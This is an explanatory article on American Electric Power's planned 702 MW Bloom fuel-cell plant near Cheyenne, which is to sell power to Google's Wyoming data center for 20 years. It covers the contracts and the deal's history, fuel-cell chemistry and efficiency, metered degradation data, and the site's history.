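# Google's 20-year agreement for 702 MW of Bloom fuel-cell power in Wyoming

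## The agreement and the companies behind it

American Electric Power (AEP), a utility based in Columbus, Ohio, plans to build a 702-megawatt power plant near Cheyenne, Wyoming, and sell the electricity to Google for 20 years. The plant would consist of fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. The cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame. The electricity is for a data center that Google announced on 5 November 2026 as its first in Wyoming. *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026), a post on Google's blog, puts the investment in the state at $17 billion.

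The plant has not been built yet, and its construction schedule and opening date are still plans. AEP has committed to buying the fuel cells and has a contract to sell the electricity, but as of mid-2026 that sale still depended on certain conditions.

Google's agreement is not with Bloom, and it was probably not made in October 2026. News reports tend to compress the details into one line, so a quick reader could get both points wrong. A typical example is ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026), a Russian trade report whose title translates roughly as "Google concluded a 20-year contract to buy 702 MW of Bloom fuel-cell energy".

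### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and power purchase agreements

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough to run a thousand one-kilowatt room heaters. It measures power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. A plant's capacity is the most power it is rated to deliver, which is 702 MW for the Cheyenne plant.

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy delivered by one megawatt of power over one hour. At full output, the Cheyenne plant would produce 702 MWh every hour, 16,848 MWh a day and about 6.15 million MWh in a year of 8,760 hours. The true figure will be lower because plants stop for maintenance and sometimes run below their rating. Engineers call the ratio of a year's actual production to the theoretical maximum the capacity factor. The 702 MW in headlines about Google's purchase is the size of the plant, and the amount of energy Google receives will depend on how the plant runs.

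Google is buying the electricity under a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant on agreed terms. The buyer in such a contract is called the offtaker. These contracts exist because most of the money for a power plant is spent before it sells any electricity. A company that built one without a buyer would be risking billions of dollars on the price of electricity years later. A power purchase agreement lets it show lenders and shareholders that it has a customer. Williams (2026) writes in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* that the 20-year term gives the developer of the Cheyenne plant certainty about its revenue. The offtaker gets a claim on the plant's output but does not get ownership of the plant.

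### Who sells what to whom

The deal involves two contracts, and AEP or one of its subsidiaries is a party to each. Bloom supplies fuel cells to an AEP subsidiary under one contract, and Google buys the electricity those cells are to produce under the other.

Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC will own the plant and sell its electricity. AEP holds 92% of the company, and funds advised by the investment firm Basalt Infrastructure Partners hold the other 8%. ServerNews, which drew on AEP's release, and publics.bg's *Инвестиция за 4 млрд. долара ще осигурява електроенергия за център на Google* (2026), a Bulgarian article relaying Reuters, give the same split. Developers commonly set up a separate company for a single large plant because it keeps the plant's contracts and debts in one place and lets an outside investor buy a share of that plant alone.

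So Google's contract is not with Bloom. Bloom earns its money by selling equipment, and Google pays the plant's owner for electricity. If the cells perform badly, Google would ordinarily take it up with Cheyenne Fuel Cell, and AEP's side would take it up with Bloom. Google also has a separate arrangement with Black Hills Corporation, a utility that will provide grid service to the same data center. According to Williams, Black Hills stresses that its deal and AEP's plant have different contracts and owners.

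When AEP first disclosed the two contracts, in January 2026, it attributed both to an unnamed "unregulated subsidiary." That may have been Cheyenne Fuel Cell, or another AEP company that later transferred the contracts.

### Regulated and unregulated business

Most of AEP's business is regulated. A regulated utility usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory, and in exchange a state commission sets its prices. The commission adds up the costs it considers reasonable, allows a return on shareholders' investment, and lets the utility collect the total from its customers. AEP's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists the results by state. In Ohio, the approved return on equity has been 9.84% since April 2026. A regulated utility that wants to build something expensive has to persuade the commission that customers should pay for it.

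In an unregulated business, the company negotiates its price with the customer instead of having a commission set it. If the project loses money, the company cannot pass the loss to households through their bills. "Unregulated" refers only to prices, so the plant must still comply with environmental law.

AEP has used Bloom's fuel cells under both systems. In 2025 its Ohio utility signed two contracts, totaling about 98 MW, to supply large customers with electricity from fuel cells. Because the utility is regulated, it submitted the contracts to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for approval. Fox (2025), reporting for public radio while the application was pending, identified the customers as Amazon's cloud business AWS and the data-center company Cologix, and quoted the utility's assurance that the costs "will never be included in our rates that other customers pay". The commission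 approved the contracts in May 2025. An opponent appealed to the Supreme Court of Ohio, calling the approval unlawful, anti-competitive and discriminatory. According to AEP, the approval became final in June 2026, when the appeals were dismissed.

The Wyoming plant is about seven times as large and has no such proceeding over its price. AEP's regulated utilities serve customers in eleven states, but not in Wyoming, so AEP has no ordinary customers there to charge for the plant. In Ohio, the utility had to promise its regulator that customers would be protected from such charges. In Wyoming, AEP's shareholders and Basalt's funds carry whatever risk the contracts leave with the owner.

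### From an option in 2024 to a named buyer in 2026

The deal began two years before Google was linked to it. On 14 November 2024, Bloom Energy (2024) announced an agreement to supply AEP with up to 1,000 MW of fuel cells, which Bloom called the largest commercial purchase of fuel cells to date. AEP placed a firm order for only 100 MW, with an option to buy the other 900 MW.

AEP (2024) presented the fuel cells as a way to get data centers running quickly while it built out the grid to serve them. The units would sit on the customers' own sites and send no power back to the grid. Bill Fehrman, AEP's chief executive, spoke of customers who wanted to expand "in our regulated footprint". AEP's current plan in Wyoming differs because Cheyenne lies outside that footprint and a 20-year sale is long for a temporary measure.

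Analysts disagreed about how much the option would matter. Utility Dive, a trade publication, noted that the full gigawatt would nearly double Bloom's total deployed capacity at the time. It reported that the investment bank Jefferies questioned whether AEP would buy that much, while the research firm Morningstar called the deal "a potential gamechanger for Bloom". The sceptics looked right for more than a year, as the Ohio contracts accounted for about 98 MW, close to the size of the firm order, and AEP had disclosed no use for the rest.

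AEP's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed American companies file when something important happens between quarterly reports, disclosed two contracts signed on 4 January 2026. In the first, AEP's unregulated subsidiary agreed unconditionally to buy "a substantial portion" of the fuel cells under its option, for about $2.65 billion. In the second, a customer agreed to take all the output of a fuel-cell plant near Cheyenne for 20 years, subject to conditions that AEP expected to be met by the second quarter. AEP described the customer only as a third party of "high investment grade", meaning that credit-rating agencies consider it very likely to pay its debts. The filing did not name Bloom either, but Reuters connected it to the 2024 agreement when it came out on 8 January, and Bloom's shares rose 14% in early trading.

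AEP also gave no figure in megawatts in January. If all 702 MW comes out of the 900 MW option, AEP has used 78% of it, which is consistent with "a substantial portion". With the first 100 MW, that would bring the total to 802 MW of the original gigawatt and mostly remove the doubt Jefferies raised in 2024, at least about orders.

The conditions were still unmet in June 2026, when the two sides agreed to extend the deadline to December 2026.

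AEP publicly announced the plant as a Google project on 14 October 2026, and dpa-AFX's *American Electric Power To Build $4 Bln Google Fuel Cell Project* (2026) confirms the date. The announcement gave the plant's capacity as 702 MW and the total investment as about $4 billion. Google made its own announcement on 5 November. According to Telecompaper's summary, *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*, AEP is to build the fuel-cell plant for the site, and the other partners are Black Hills Energy, the pipeline company Tallgrass Energy and the developer Related Digital. The summary also reports that Google has pledged to pay for all of its own energy.

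### Did Google sign a new contract in October?

Probably not. The evidence points to Google having been the unnamed customer all along, with October merely the month in which AEP said so.

Google is probably the unnamed customer that bought the entire output of a fuel-cell plant near Cheyenne from AEP's subsidiary in January, for 20 years. In June the parties extended that contract to December, and in October AEP announced a fuel-cell plant near Cheyenne with a 20-year sale to Google. If these are two different sales, then either AEP is planning two large fuel-cell plants in the same place, or it replaced its first customer with another on the same terms within four months of the extension. Either is possible, but nothing in the coverage suggests it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also fits the description "high investment grade", although so do plenty of other large companies.

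*AEP to invest $4bn in Wyoming fuel cell project for Google* (Holloway, 2026) describes the October project as building on the January equipment purchase. This links the fuel cells bought in January to Google's plant, but it does not fully establish who signed the sale.

The parties may have transferred the January agreement to Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC, amended it when they moved the deadline, or signed a new version before the announcement. A lawyer might then call the October agreement new even though the deal was old. Another company may also have signed in January and later transferred its position to Google. The identification is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

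*AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear generators* (Howland, 2026), an article mainly about another AEP purchase, describes the project as "under contract to Google", which is accurate on any of these readings. In October 2026, AEP named Google as the buyer under a 20-year agreement that an AEP subsidiary had most likely signed on 4 January. The evidence does not establish that Google signed the agreement in October. Some of the confusion may come from Google's agreement with Black Hills, which publics.bg reports was signed earlier that month.

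If the contract is from January, Google conditionally committed to the plant ten months before it announced the data center. The October announcement brought Bloom no new order, because the fuel cells for Cheyenne were the ones AEP had already bought in January. Adding that purchase to the October announcement would count the same cells twice.

### Where the project stands

AEP aims to start construction in 2026 and have the plant in full operation by the end of 2028. ServerNews and publics.bg reported in mid-October that construction had yet to start, and Williams wrote that AEP had not confirmed whether it had broken ground. Williams's article contains little beyond company statements, but it agrees with the other reports on this point. Telecompaper's summary of Google's November announcement still described construction as a future event, and no start had been confirmed by then, with less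 than two months of 2026 left.

AEP's commitment to buy the fuel cells is unconditional, which makes the purchase the firmest part of the project. The contract for the sale to Google is signed, but its conditions must be met by December 2026. AEP named Google as the buyer in October, which suggests that both sides expected to go ahead but does not show that they had met those conditions.

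## How a solid oxide fuel cell makes electricity from gas, and how it wears

AEP has committed to buy solid oxide fuel cells, which are made of ceramic and work at high temperature. Like a battery, each cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a layer that lets charged atoms through and blocks electrons. Unlike a battery, which stops when it has used up the chemicals sealed inside it, a fuel cell runs for as long as gas and air flow in. Its materials slowly deteriorate, however, and the main dispute about Bloom's product is how quickly this happens.

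### From methane to electric current

Natural gas is mostly methane (CH₄). A filter first removes sulfur, which would poison the nickel in the fuel-side electrode. In the hot core of the machine, methane then reacts with steam to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen, a step that engineers call reforming:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Reforming absorbs heat, which the working cells supply. Some of the carbon monoxide reacts with more steam to give carbon dioxide and extra hydrogen.

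Meanwhile air flows over the other electrode, the cathode. Oxygen molecules there take up electrons and become oxide ions, which are oxygen atoms carrying two extra electrons each:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The ions cross the electrolyte, a thin ceramic sheet with gaps in its crystal structure where oxygen atoms are missing. They hop from gap to gap, but move quickly only when the ceramic is very hot. Bloom Energy (2025) gives a core temperature above 800°C for its machines. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, cannot cross.

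At the anode, on the fuel side, the ions meet the reformed gas and give up their extra electrons:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

The electrons cannot return through the ceramic, so they flow to the cathode through an outer circuit as electric current. The steps add up to CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, the same equation as for burning methane, and eight electrons pass through the circuit for each methane molecule.

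In Bloom's cells, oxide ions cross the ceramic from the air side to the fuel side, according to Panati's *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells*, a 2026 slide deck from Bloom. These ions can oxidize carbon monoxide as well as hydrogen, so the cells can run on reformed natural gas. The low-temperature polymer cells in hydrogen cars conduct hydrogen ions instead, and they need nearly pure hydrogen because carbon monoxide poisons them. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *Staff Report of Investigation* (2025), on AEP's planned fuel-cell plant for Amazon in the city of Hilliard, mistakenly describes hydrogen ions passing through the ceramic toward the air side.

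The anode also makes more steam than reforming uses, so a running system can recycle its own steam. Bloom says its systems consume no water in normal operation. According to Ohio Power Siting Board staff, the Hilliard plant would use water to make steam at startup but would not need large amounts to operate.

### From a single cell to 702 MW

One cell delivers less than a volt, so manufacturers connect cells in series, with metal plates between them, to form a stack. Bloom puts stacks into power modules of about 65 kilowatts (kW) each and sells a cabinet of five modules as the Energy Server. According to Bloom Energy's data sheet (2026), the current model is rated at 325 kW, weighs 13 metric tons and is 9 meters long. An installation also needs equipment to clean the gas and electronics to convert the cells' direct current into the alternating current that grids and most buildings use.

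In Panati's slides, ten servers make a "stamp" of 3.25 MW, and eight stamps make a block, which Bloom rounds to 25 MW although the sum is 26. On these figures, 702 MW is exactly 27 blocks, or 2,160 servers containing 10,800 modules. The exact fit suggests that 702 MW is the sum of all the servers' ratings, with no spare units left out of the count, though it could be a coincidence. At Hilliard, AEP plans about 228 servers for a plant it rates at 72.9 MW, but 228 servers of the current model would add up to 74.1 MW, so the Cheyenne plant might also have a few more than 2,160.

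Bloom's fuel cells need more land than its advertising implies. When it announced the AEP supply agreement in 2024, Bloom Energy claimed a density of 100 MW per acre. That is roughly the density of fuel-cell units packed edge to edge, with no room for transformers, pipes or technicians. The Hilliard design puts 72.9 MW on 6.4 acres, or about 11 MW per acre. At that density, the Cheyenne plant would cover about 62 acres.

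### Why efficiency is high, and why some heat is always lost

A gas turbine burns fuel to make hot gas, which spins blades that drive a generator. Like any heat engine, it must lose some heat in its exhaust, and the maximum share it can turn into motion depends on how hot it can run. A fuel cell converts chemical energy directly into electricity, so this limit does not apply to it.

It has losses of its own, and a short formula shows where they arise. One mole of methane (16 grams) contains 802 kilojoules of energy. The eight moles of electrons it releases carry 772 kilojoules for every volt at which the cell delivers them. The efficiency of the whole machine is therefore roughly

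efficiency = 0.96 × V × u × a

where V is the voltage of each cell, u is the share of the fuel that reacts in the cells, and a is the share of the electricity left after the machine has run its own fans and converted the current. With typical values of 0.8 volts, 85% and 92%, the result is 60%. Those inputs are illustrative and do not come from Bloom, but 60% is the figure that Panati gives for Bloom's cells when new.

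None of the three factors can reach its ideal value. With no current flowing, a methane-fed cell would deliver slightly over one volt but no power. Once current flows, the ceramic's resistance to the ions and the energy needed to drive the electrode reactions both lower the voltage, and the lost energy becomes heat. Some fuel must also pass through unreacted, because the voltage collapses and the anode suffers damage where fuel runs out. The system burns the leftover fuel to keep itself hot.

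Running a cell at a lower current reduces its resistance losses, so fuel cells tend to be more efficient at part load, whereas turbines become less efficient.

Hydrogen is a simpler fuel than methane for this kind of cell, since it needs no reforming and the cell's only product is water. But it is less efficient, because reforming methane takes heat that the stack would otherwise waste and stores it as chemical energy. The reformed gas contains about a quarter more energy than the original methane. At 0.8 volts, a cell turns about 77% of the energy in the methane it consumes into electricity, compared with about 64% for hydrogen. Bloom says its machines can run on pure hydrogen or a blend, but the Cheyenne plant is to run on natural gas.

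### How much gas the plant would need

The efficiency of gas equipment can be calculated on two bases, and confusing them causes errors of about ten percent. Burning gas produces steam, and the higher heating value includes the heat that steam would release if it condensed, while the lower heating value excludes it. Bloom uses the lower heating value, which gives a larger percentage. Its 54% average lifetime efficiency is 48.8% on the higher heating value. Efficiencies here use the lower heating value unless stated otherwise.

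At 54% efficiency, generating 702 MW of electricity requires 1,300 MW of gas energy (702 ÷ 0.54), of which about 600 MW becomes heat. The plant would use 31,200 MWh of gas energy a day, or about 106 billion British thermal units (Btu). *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*, Patel's investigation for the news outlet Hunterbrook Media, cites the New York state energy agency's assumption of 1,032 Btu per cubic foot of gas on the higher heating value. That is about 932 Btu on the lower heating value, so the plant would need about 114 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly as much as 600,000 American homes use on average.

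Bloom's data sheet gives "cumulative" efficiency, meaning the average since the machine started, as 65% to 53%. The table applies that range and three other efficiencies to the Cheyenne plant. All rows assume full output around the clock.

| Efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Gas energy (MW) | Million cubic feet a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Top of Bloom's data-sheet range | 1,080 | 95 |
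| 60% | New cells, according to Panati | 1,170 | 103 |
| 54% | Bloom's lifetime average | 1,300 | 114 |
| 53% | Bottom of Bloom's data-sheet range | 1,325 | 116 |
| 50% | Repair-or-replace level in a 2025 Bloom contract | 1,404 | 123 |

The 65% at the top of the range deserves little weight in planning. Panati's figure for new cells is lower, at 60%, and Bloom Energy's *Energy Server 5* (2016), the data sheet for a model ten years older, gives the same range of 65% to 53%. Unless a decade of development left efficiency unchanged, the range is too loose to describe a particular model.

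For comparison, the New Mexico Air Quality Bureau's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), a draft from July, covers a planned 2,462 MW Bloom plant for a data center near Santa Teresa. It would cap gas use at 136,782 million cubic feet a year and output at 21.57 million MWh, which is what the plant would generate at full capacity all year. These limits work out to about 6,340 cubic feet per MWh, which implies an efficiency near 58%. At that rate, 702 MW of fuel cells would use 107 million cubic feet a day. The limits are legal ceilings for a plant that has yet to run, not evidence of performance, but they suggest that the applicant was planning on cells more efficient than Bloom's own lifetime average. At 54% efficiency, the New Mexico plant would reach its gas limit at about 94% of its permitted output.

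Some of the waste heat is hot enough to use. Bloom says the exhaust heat available above 350°C amounts to more than 36% of the fuel energy, and Panati proposes using it to drive chillers for data centers. Bloom claims a total efficiency above 90% with such equipment. That figure counts heat as well as electricity, and using the heat this way doesn't reduce the gas needed to generate 702 MW of power.

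### The comparison with turbines

A simple-cycle (or open-cycle) gas turbine plant releases the turbine's hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam that drives a second turbine.

Panati compares Bloom's 54% efficiency with 37% to 40% for simple-cycle turbines and piston engines. That range is fair for many machines of the size that data centers install on site, but a little low for the best, since manufacturers rate their largest simple-cycle turbines at about 43% to 44%. Compared with a 40% efficient turbine, the fuel cells would use 26% less gas to make the same electricity.

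Panati's comparison omits combined-cycle plants, which are harder for fuel cells to beat. Manufacturers rate the largest new ones at about 64% efficiency. At that efficiency, a plant would need about 96 million cubic feet of gas a day to make 702 MW, and Bloom's cells at 54% would need 19% more. The 64% is for a new machine at full load in good conditions, so it is fairer to compare it with Bloom's 60% for new cells, which is still lower. Older combined-cycle plants are less efficient than Bloom's cells. In US federal statistics, such plants average about 7,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour on the higher heating value, or roughly 50% on Bloom's basis.

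Cheyenne's altitude, about 6,000 feet, complicates the choice between turbines and fuel cells. A turbine takes in a fixed volume of air, so in the thinner air there it loses around a fifth of its sea-level output. Panati argues that fuel cells lose much less. A developer would have to buy more turbines to make up for the lost output, but the altitude barely changes how much gas each megawatt-hour takes.

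The fuel cells are more efficient than the small turbines a developer could install, but less efficient than the best large power stations. Efficiency alone would be a weak reason to choose them over a new combined-cycle plant, and AEP's reasons have had more to do with speed of deployment.

### What ages inside a stack

Keeping thin layers of ceramic and metal above 800°C for years damages them in several ways. Nickel grains in the anode clump, which leaves fewer places where fuel, ions and electrons meet. The metal plates between the cells form an oxide layer that resists the current. Chromium evaporates from the plates and settles on the cathode. The layers also expand at slightly different rates, so every shutdown and restart strains the ceramic and the seals around it.

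Most of this damage raises the cell's internal resistance, which lowers its voltage. In the formula above, a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 volts cuts efficiency from 60% to 54%, so the cell uses more gas for each megawatt-hour. The lost electricity becomes heat. An operator can hold output steady for a while by pushing more current through the stack, but this takes more fuel and lowers the voltage further. Eventually the stack reaches its limits, and output falls until someone replaces it.

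Bloom guarantees its customers a level of output and efficiency, and these guarantees influence when it replaces equipment. Patel found a 2025 contract with Fresno County, California, under which Bloom owes damages if cumulative efficiency is below 54% at the end of a year. If it is below 50%, Bloom must repair or replace the system within 90 days. In older filings, the typical guarantees were 52% for efficiency and 95% of rated capacity for output.

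### How long Bloom says its stacks last

The lifetimes Bloom reports have risen. In its 2018 prospectus, the company said that early stacks had typically lasted 12 to 18 months, and that from 2017 it expected an average of more than five years. In 2019 it put the median life at 1.9 years for units from 2011 and 4.7 years for units from 2015. Panati's slides give an average module life for each of six generations, from 1.9 years for the first to more than five for the sixth.

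The last of these figures must be a projection, because Bloom deployed the sixth generation in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 no module of that kind had been running for even three years. The five-year life stated for the fifth generation, deployed from 2022 to 2024, must also be a projection. Both projections may be good, but Bloom seems to have become more careful. Patel notes that Bloom's 2024 impact report predicted a median of five years before refurbishment, and that the 2025 edition dropped the prediction.

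Bloom's warranty liability rose from $20.0 million at the end of 2025 to $77.8 million in June 2026. According to Patel, Bloom attributed higher guarantee costs in its quarterly filing to "the effects of fleet degradation".

### What the meters recorded

Government agencies and state-owned utilities meter many Bloom systems and publish the readings. Patel compiled them into the most complete independent record available. A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook Media was betting against Bloom's shares when the article appeared, so Hunterbrook had a financial interest in an unfavorable interpretation. Bloom did not respond to Hunterbrook's questions. However, anyone can check the published readings.

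The table gives Patel's main results. The original efficiencies are on the higher heating value, and the table converts them to Bloom's basis.

| Data | Sample and period | Efficiency | Output as a share of rated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 37 systems, 2014–2025, most metered for about three years | 58% when new, then falling 2.7 points a year | About 90% in the first year, 80% in the last |
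| California | 234 projects, 92 MW, mostly 2012–2023 | Median 62% in the first three months, 56% in year two, 53% in year five | Median 84% |
| Delaware, original cells | One fleet, 30 MW when complete, 2012–2019 | 58% at first, about 49% from 2015 | About 86% on average over both periods |
| Delaware, replacement cells | 27.5 MW, 2019–2025 | 58% at first, 52% by 2023, 54% in May 2025 | As above |
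| US federal filings | 126 plants, 245 MW, 2011–2025 | 56% when new, 52% within two years | Below 95% at 110 of 111 reliably metered plants |
| Yeongwol, South Korea | 15 MW, from 2021 | 56% falling to 51% in three years | 95% falling to 77% |
| Honam, South Korea | 15 MW, from 2021 | 56% falling to 51% by late 2024 | Near 100% falling to 78% |
| Bundang, South Korea | 8.35 MW, 2022 to June 2026 | Not given | 95% in 2023, 90% in early 2026 |

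The federal data overlap with the state data, so the rows are not all separate samples. Patel gives a starting efficiency of 58% for a fourth Korean plant, Bukpyeong, which would convert to 64% at the lower heating value. That is higher than Bloom's own figure for new cells, so the utility may already have been using the lower heating value.

Patel concludes, mostly from data on 37 New York systems, that the cells wear out well before five years. All 37 fell below 52%, after a median of 20 months, and 28 fell to 50%, the level at which the Fresno contract would require repair or replacement. Judging by each system's rate of decline, the median time to reach 50% was under three years, and only one system was on course to last five.

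Bloom had objected to the New York data before, when the short-seller Hindenburg Research used them in 2019. Bloom argued that metering sometimes began up to 538 days after a unit had started, and that boosters and batteries at a few sites lowered the readings. Patel allowed for both and still found 30 of the 37 below 52% within about four years.

Bloom's other objection, that the right measure is cumulative efficiency, is stronger. A system that starts at 58% and loses 2.7 points a year falls below 50% in just under three years, but its average efficiency since startup stays above 50% for nearly six. A contract that tests the cumulative figure would therefore not force a replacement until after year five, and Bloom could truthfully report a five-year life for the same cells that Patel considers worn out at three. But by the time the average fell to 50%, the system would be running at about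 42%, no better than a good simple-cycle turbine, so whoever paid for the gas would have reason to want new stacks sooner.

Bloom's average efficiency is better in the independent data than a reader would expect from Patel's headline. The California medians for years two to five average 54%, the same lifetime efficiency that Bloom advertises. Patel points out that the decline flattens after the first year, as it would if Bloom were replacing the worst modules. That is plausible, and it would mean that 54% describes a fleet under regular repair. In the federal data, 82 of the 126 plants have a cumulative efficiency of at least 52%.

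The evidence on whether newer cells last longer is mixed. In Delaware, the original cells fell below 52% about two years after the first of them started, and the replacements took about four, though repairs may have helped. This doesn't fit well with Patel's claim that the replacements declined at the same rate as the originals. In New York, systems installed from 2014 to 2018 have averaged roughly 83% of their rated output, compared with about 94% for the one installed in 2023, but a single system is a small sample.

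Bloom's record is weakest on output. Almost no metered plant averaged 95% of its rating over its life, and Delaware's fleet reached that level in only four of 156 months. Low meter readings can mean that cells have worn, but also that someone switched them off or that a building needed less power that day. Shutdowns and low demand may explain part of the shortfall at shops and offices, but they are a poor explanation for Delaware and the Korean plants, which exist to supply utilities. If the Cheyenne plant has a true installed capacity of 702 MW and performs like the median California project, it will average about 590 MW, compared with 667 MW at 95%.

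### Twenty years of replacements

Google's 20-year contract outlasts any stack that Bloom has made. If modules last five years, the Cheyenne plant will need all 10,800 of them replaced three times, at around years 5, 10 and 15. If they last three years, it will need six rounds of replacement.

If replacements are spread evenly, the plant needs 2,160 modules a year in the five-year case, or about six a day, and 3,600 a year in the three-year case, or about ten a day. That is 140 or 234 MW of new cells a year, compared with the 2,000 MW a year that Panati gives as Bloom's manufacturing capacity for 2026. The price of the electricity depends heavily on who pays for the replacements.

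Replacing modules need not interrupt the supply, because a technician can take out one while the others run. Once the modules vary in age, the plant's efficiency should stay near the lifetime average. But AEP plans to have the whole plant running by the end of 2028, so most of the original modules will be similar in age and will tend to wear out together, around 2031 on the pessimistic estimate and 2033 on Bloom's.

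### From 80 MW to 702 MW

The largest Bloom installation now running is a pair of neighboring 40 MW plants in Chungju, South Korea. Bloom Energy (2024) announced them together as the largest single-site fuel-cell installation in history. The first, with 120 servers, began commercial operation on 20 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Eteonics Begins Commercial Operation of High-Efficiency Fuel Cell Power Plant*. The second followed on 22 April 2026, according to Akrostec's *Catalyst Event* (2026), a brief stock-market notice that matches the earlier schedule.

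Cheyenne would be almost nine times the size of the pair and nearly three times the size of all 126 American plants in Patel's federal data combined. POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026) reports that the data-center operator Equinix has more than 100 MW of Bloom cells, but these were installed over a decade at many sites. AEP's plant at Hilliard is still in development. Martin (2026) reported in *Hydrogen Fuel Cell News* in September that the city had withdrawn its appeal against the permit. AEP's application gave September 2027 as the approximate start date for service.

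Bloom prefers to cite its total deployments. Its February 2026 data sheet lists more than 1,500 MW across more than 1,200 sites, while other Bloom presentations from around the same time list more than 1,800 MW and more than 2,050 MW. The total evidently depends on the cutoff date or on what Bloom includes. Based on the data sheet's figures, the average site has about 1.25 MW, or four servers.

Bloom responds to doubts about size by pointing out that the plant is modular, which is a strong argument. A turbine nine times as powerful needs a new design, with new stresses and new ways to fail, while a larger fuel-cell plant uses more of the same cabinets. The chemistry in a module at Cheyenne would be the same as in Chungju, and one module's failure would reduce the plant's capacity by less than 0.01%. With thousands of modules, random failures average out, so the operator can predict quite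 well how many will be out of service on a given day.

The whole plant also has the weaknesses of its individual units. If the typical server delivers 85% of its rating after some years, 2,160 of them will deliver about 85% of 702 MW. It is too early to tell from Chungju whether the current model does better, because the plant's older half has not completed a year of commercial operation. Its owner expects about 330,000 MWh a year from the first 40 MW, a capacity factor of 94%. Older Bloom plants in Korea started near that level before they declined.

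The averaging also doesn't work for faults that hit many modules at once. A manufacturing defect in one batch, a software error, a lapse in sulfur removal or a drop in gas pressure could cause such a fault. The modules share pipes, transformers, switchgear and controls, which do have to grow with the plant. Following a data center's sudden changes in demand without a large grid to absorb them also becomes a bigger task as the plant grows. Chungju offers little guidance on this because it feeds the public grid. The largest off-grid example in Panati's slides is a 7.8 MW system at a semiconductor company in Pennsylvania, one-ninetieth the size of the plant planned for Cheyenne.

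## What 702 MW supplies at the Cheyenne data center

The fuel cells would power Google's campus alongside gas turbines, batteries and a connection to the public grid. At full size the campus would draw about 1,800 MW, the figure its developers announced in 2025 and Black Hills was still using in the summer of 2026. AEP's 702 MW fuel-cell plant could supply at most 39% of that.

### From capacity to energy

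At a capacity factor of 90%, the plant's output in a year would be:

702 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 5.53 million MWh

That is an average output of 632 MW. The 90% is a round assumption, and Bloom's metered record is consistent with a lower figure. At 84%, the median for the California projects in Patel's data, the plant would make 5.17 million MWh a year. At the 95% that Bloom has typically guaranteed, it would make 5.84 million.

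A campus drawing 1,800 MW all year would use 15.8 million MWh. At a 90% capacity factor, the fuel cells would supply 35% of that. Data centers rarely draw their maximum all year, so the share could be higher.

Google's demand will take years to build up, and the county's planning director expects construction to continue until 2031. The plant's early capacity factor may therefore depend more on how many buildings are open than on how well the fuel cells work.

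### Why 702 MW of wind would be different

Wyoming is one of the windiest states, and a wind farm at a good site there has a capacity factor of about 40%. A 702 MW wind farm would produce about 2.5 million MWh a year, less than half of the fuel cells' 5.5 million MWh. Matching the fuel cells' output would take about 1,580 MW of turbines.

Even then, the wind farm would not provide the same service, because its power is not firm, meaning available whenever the customer wants it, apart from breakdowns. When the wind drops across southeast Wyoming, most of the turbines there slow down together, whereas fuel-cell modules mostly fail one at a time. Building more turbines nearby helps little on a calm evening, so a data center relying on wind needs storage or another power source large enough to supply it until the wind picks up.

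The fuel cells' firm capacity is still likely to be less than 702 MW, because the cells produce less power as they wear. It also depends on an uninterrupted gas supply, which a wind farm doesn't need.

### One site, several names

The site is about eight miles south of Cheyenne, on land the Lazy D Grazing Association had held as a ranch since 1965. The newsletter measuredai, which covers data-center infrastructure, has the fullest history of the project, which it traced through county, state and federal records in August 2026.

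On 24 July 2025, Tallgrass and Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, announced a 1,800 MW campus there, known as Project Jade, that could grow to 10,000 MW. In October the county approved a zoning change for the 1,375-acre Switchgrass Industrial Park, with 716 acres for the data center and 659 for power generation. Lazy D transferred the land to a Tallgrass subsidiary, Cheyenne Power Hub, in December.

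The fuel cells were part of the plan early on. According to Cleanview's *Project Jade*, a profile of the site, BFC Power applied to Wyoming's environmental regulator on 25 September 2025 for permission to build and run up to 900 MW of Bloom's cells. Laramie County's commissioners unanimously approved the site plans for the data center and the power plant on 6 January 2026, two days after AEP signed its contracts.

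Crusoe left the project in June. It announced on the 9th that it had paused development at its customer's request, and Black Hills Corp. responded the next day that the project "has not been paused" and was on course to enter service from early 2028. Bloomberg reported that Google had been unhappy with the costs and timetable under Crusoe. Google then filed its own site plans through a subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings, and the campus became Project Tembo. The new plans reduced the campus from five data center buildings to four, and from 4.0 million square feet to 3.08 million.

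On 6 November, the day after Google announced its $17 billion investment, Crusoe said in a statement that Google had acquired the site. *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian trade report on the sale, treats Project Jade, Project Tembo and the $17 billion data center as the same development.

AEP's fuel-cell plant is also part of the Cheyenne data center project. The county's plans show three fuel-cell yards next to the data center, on 86.8 acres that Tallgrass leased to an AEP subsidiary in January 2026. measuredai identifies the subsidiary as Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC. Cleanview had earlier called AEP's involvement likely but unconfirmed. The lease also makes it more likely that Google was AEP's unnamed customer in January, since AEP was already renting land beside the campus that Google would take over.

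### From 900 MW to 702 MW

No one has publicly explained why BFC Power's figure is 900 MW and AEP's is 702 MW. The project may not have been cut, since 900 MW is the limit in the air permit, and developers often request more capacity than they expect to build so that they won't have to apply again if they exceed it.

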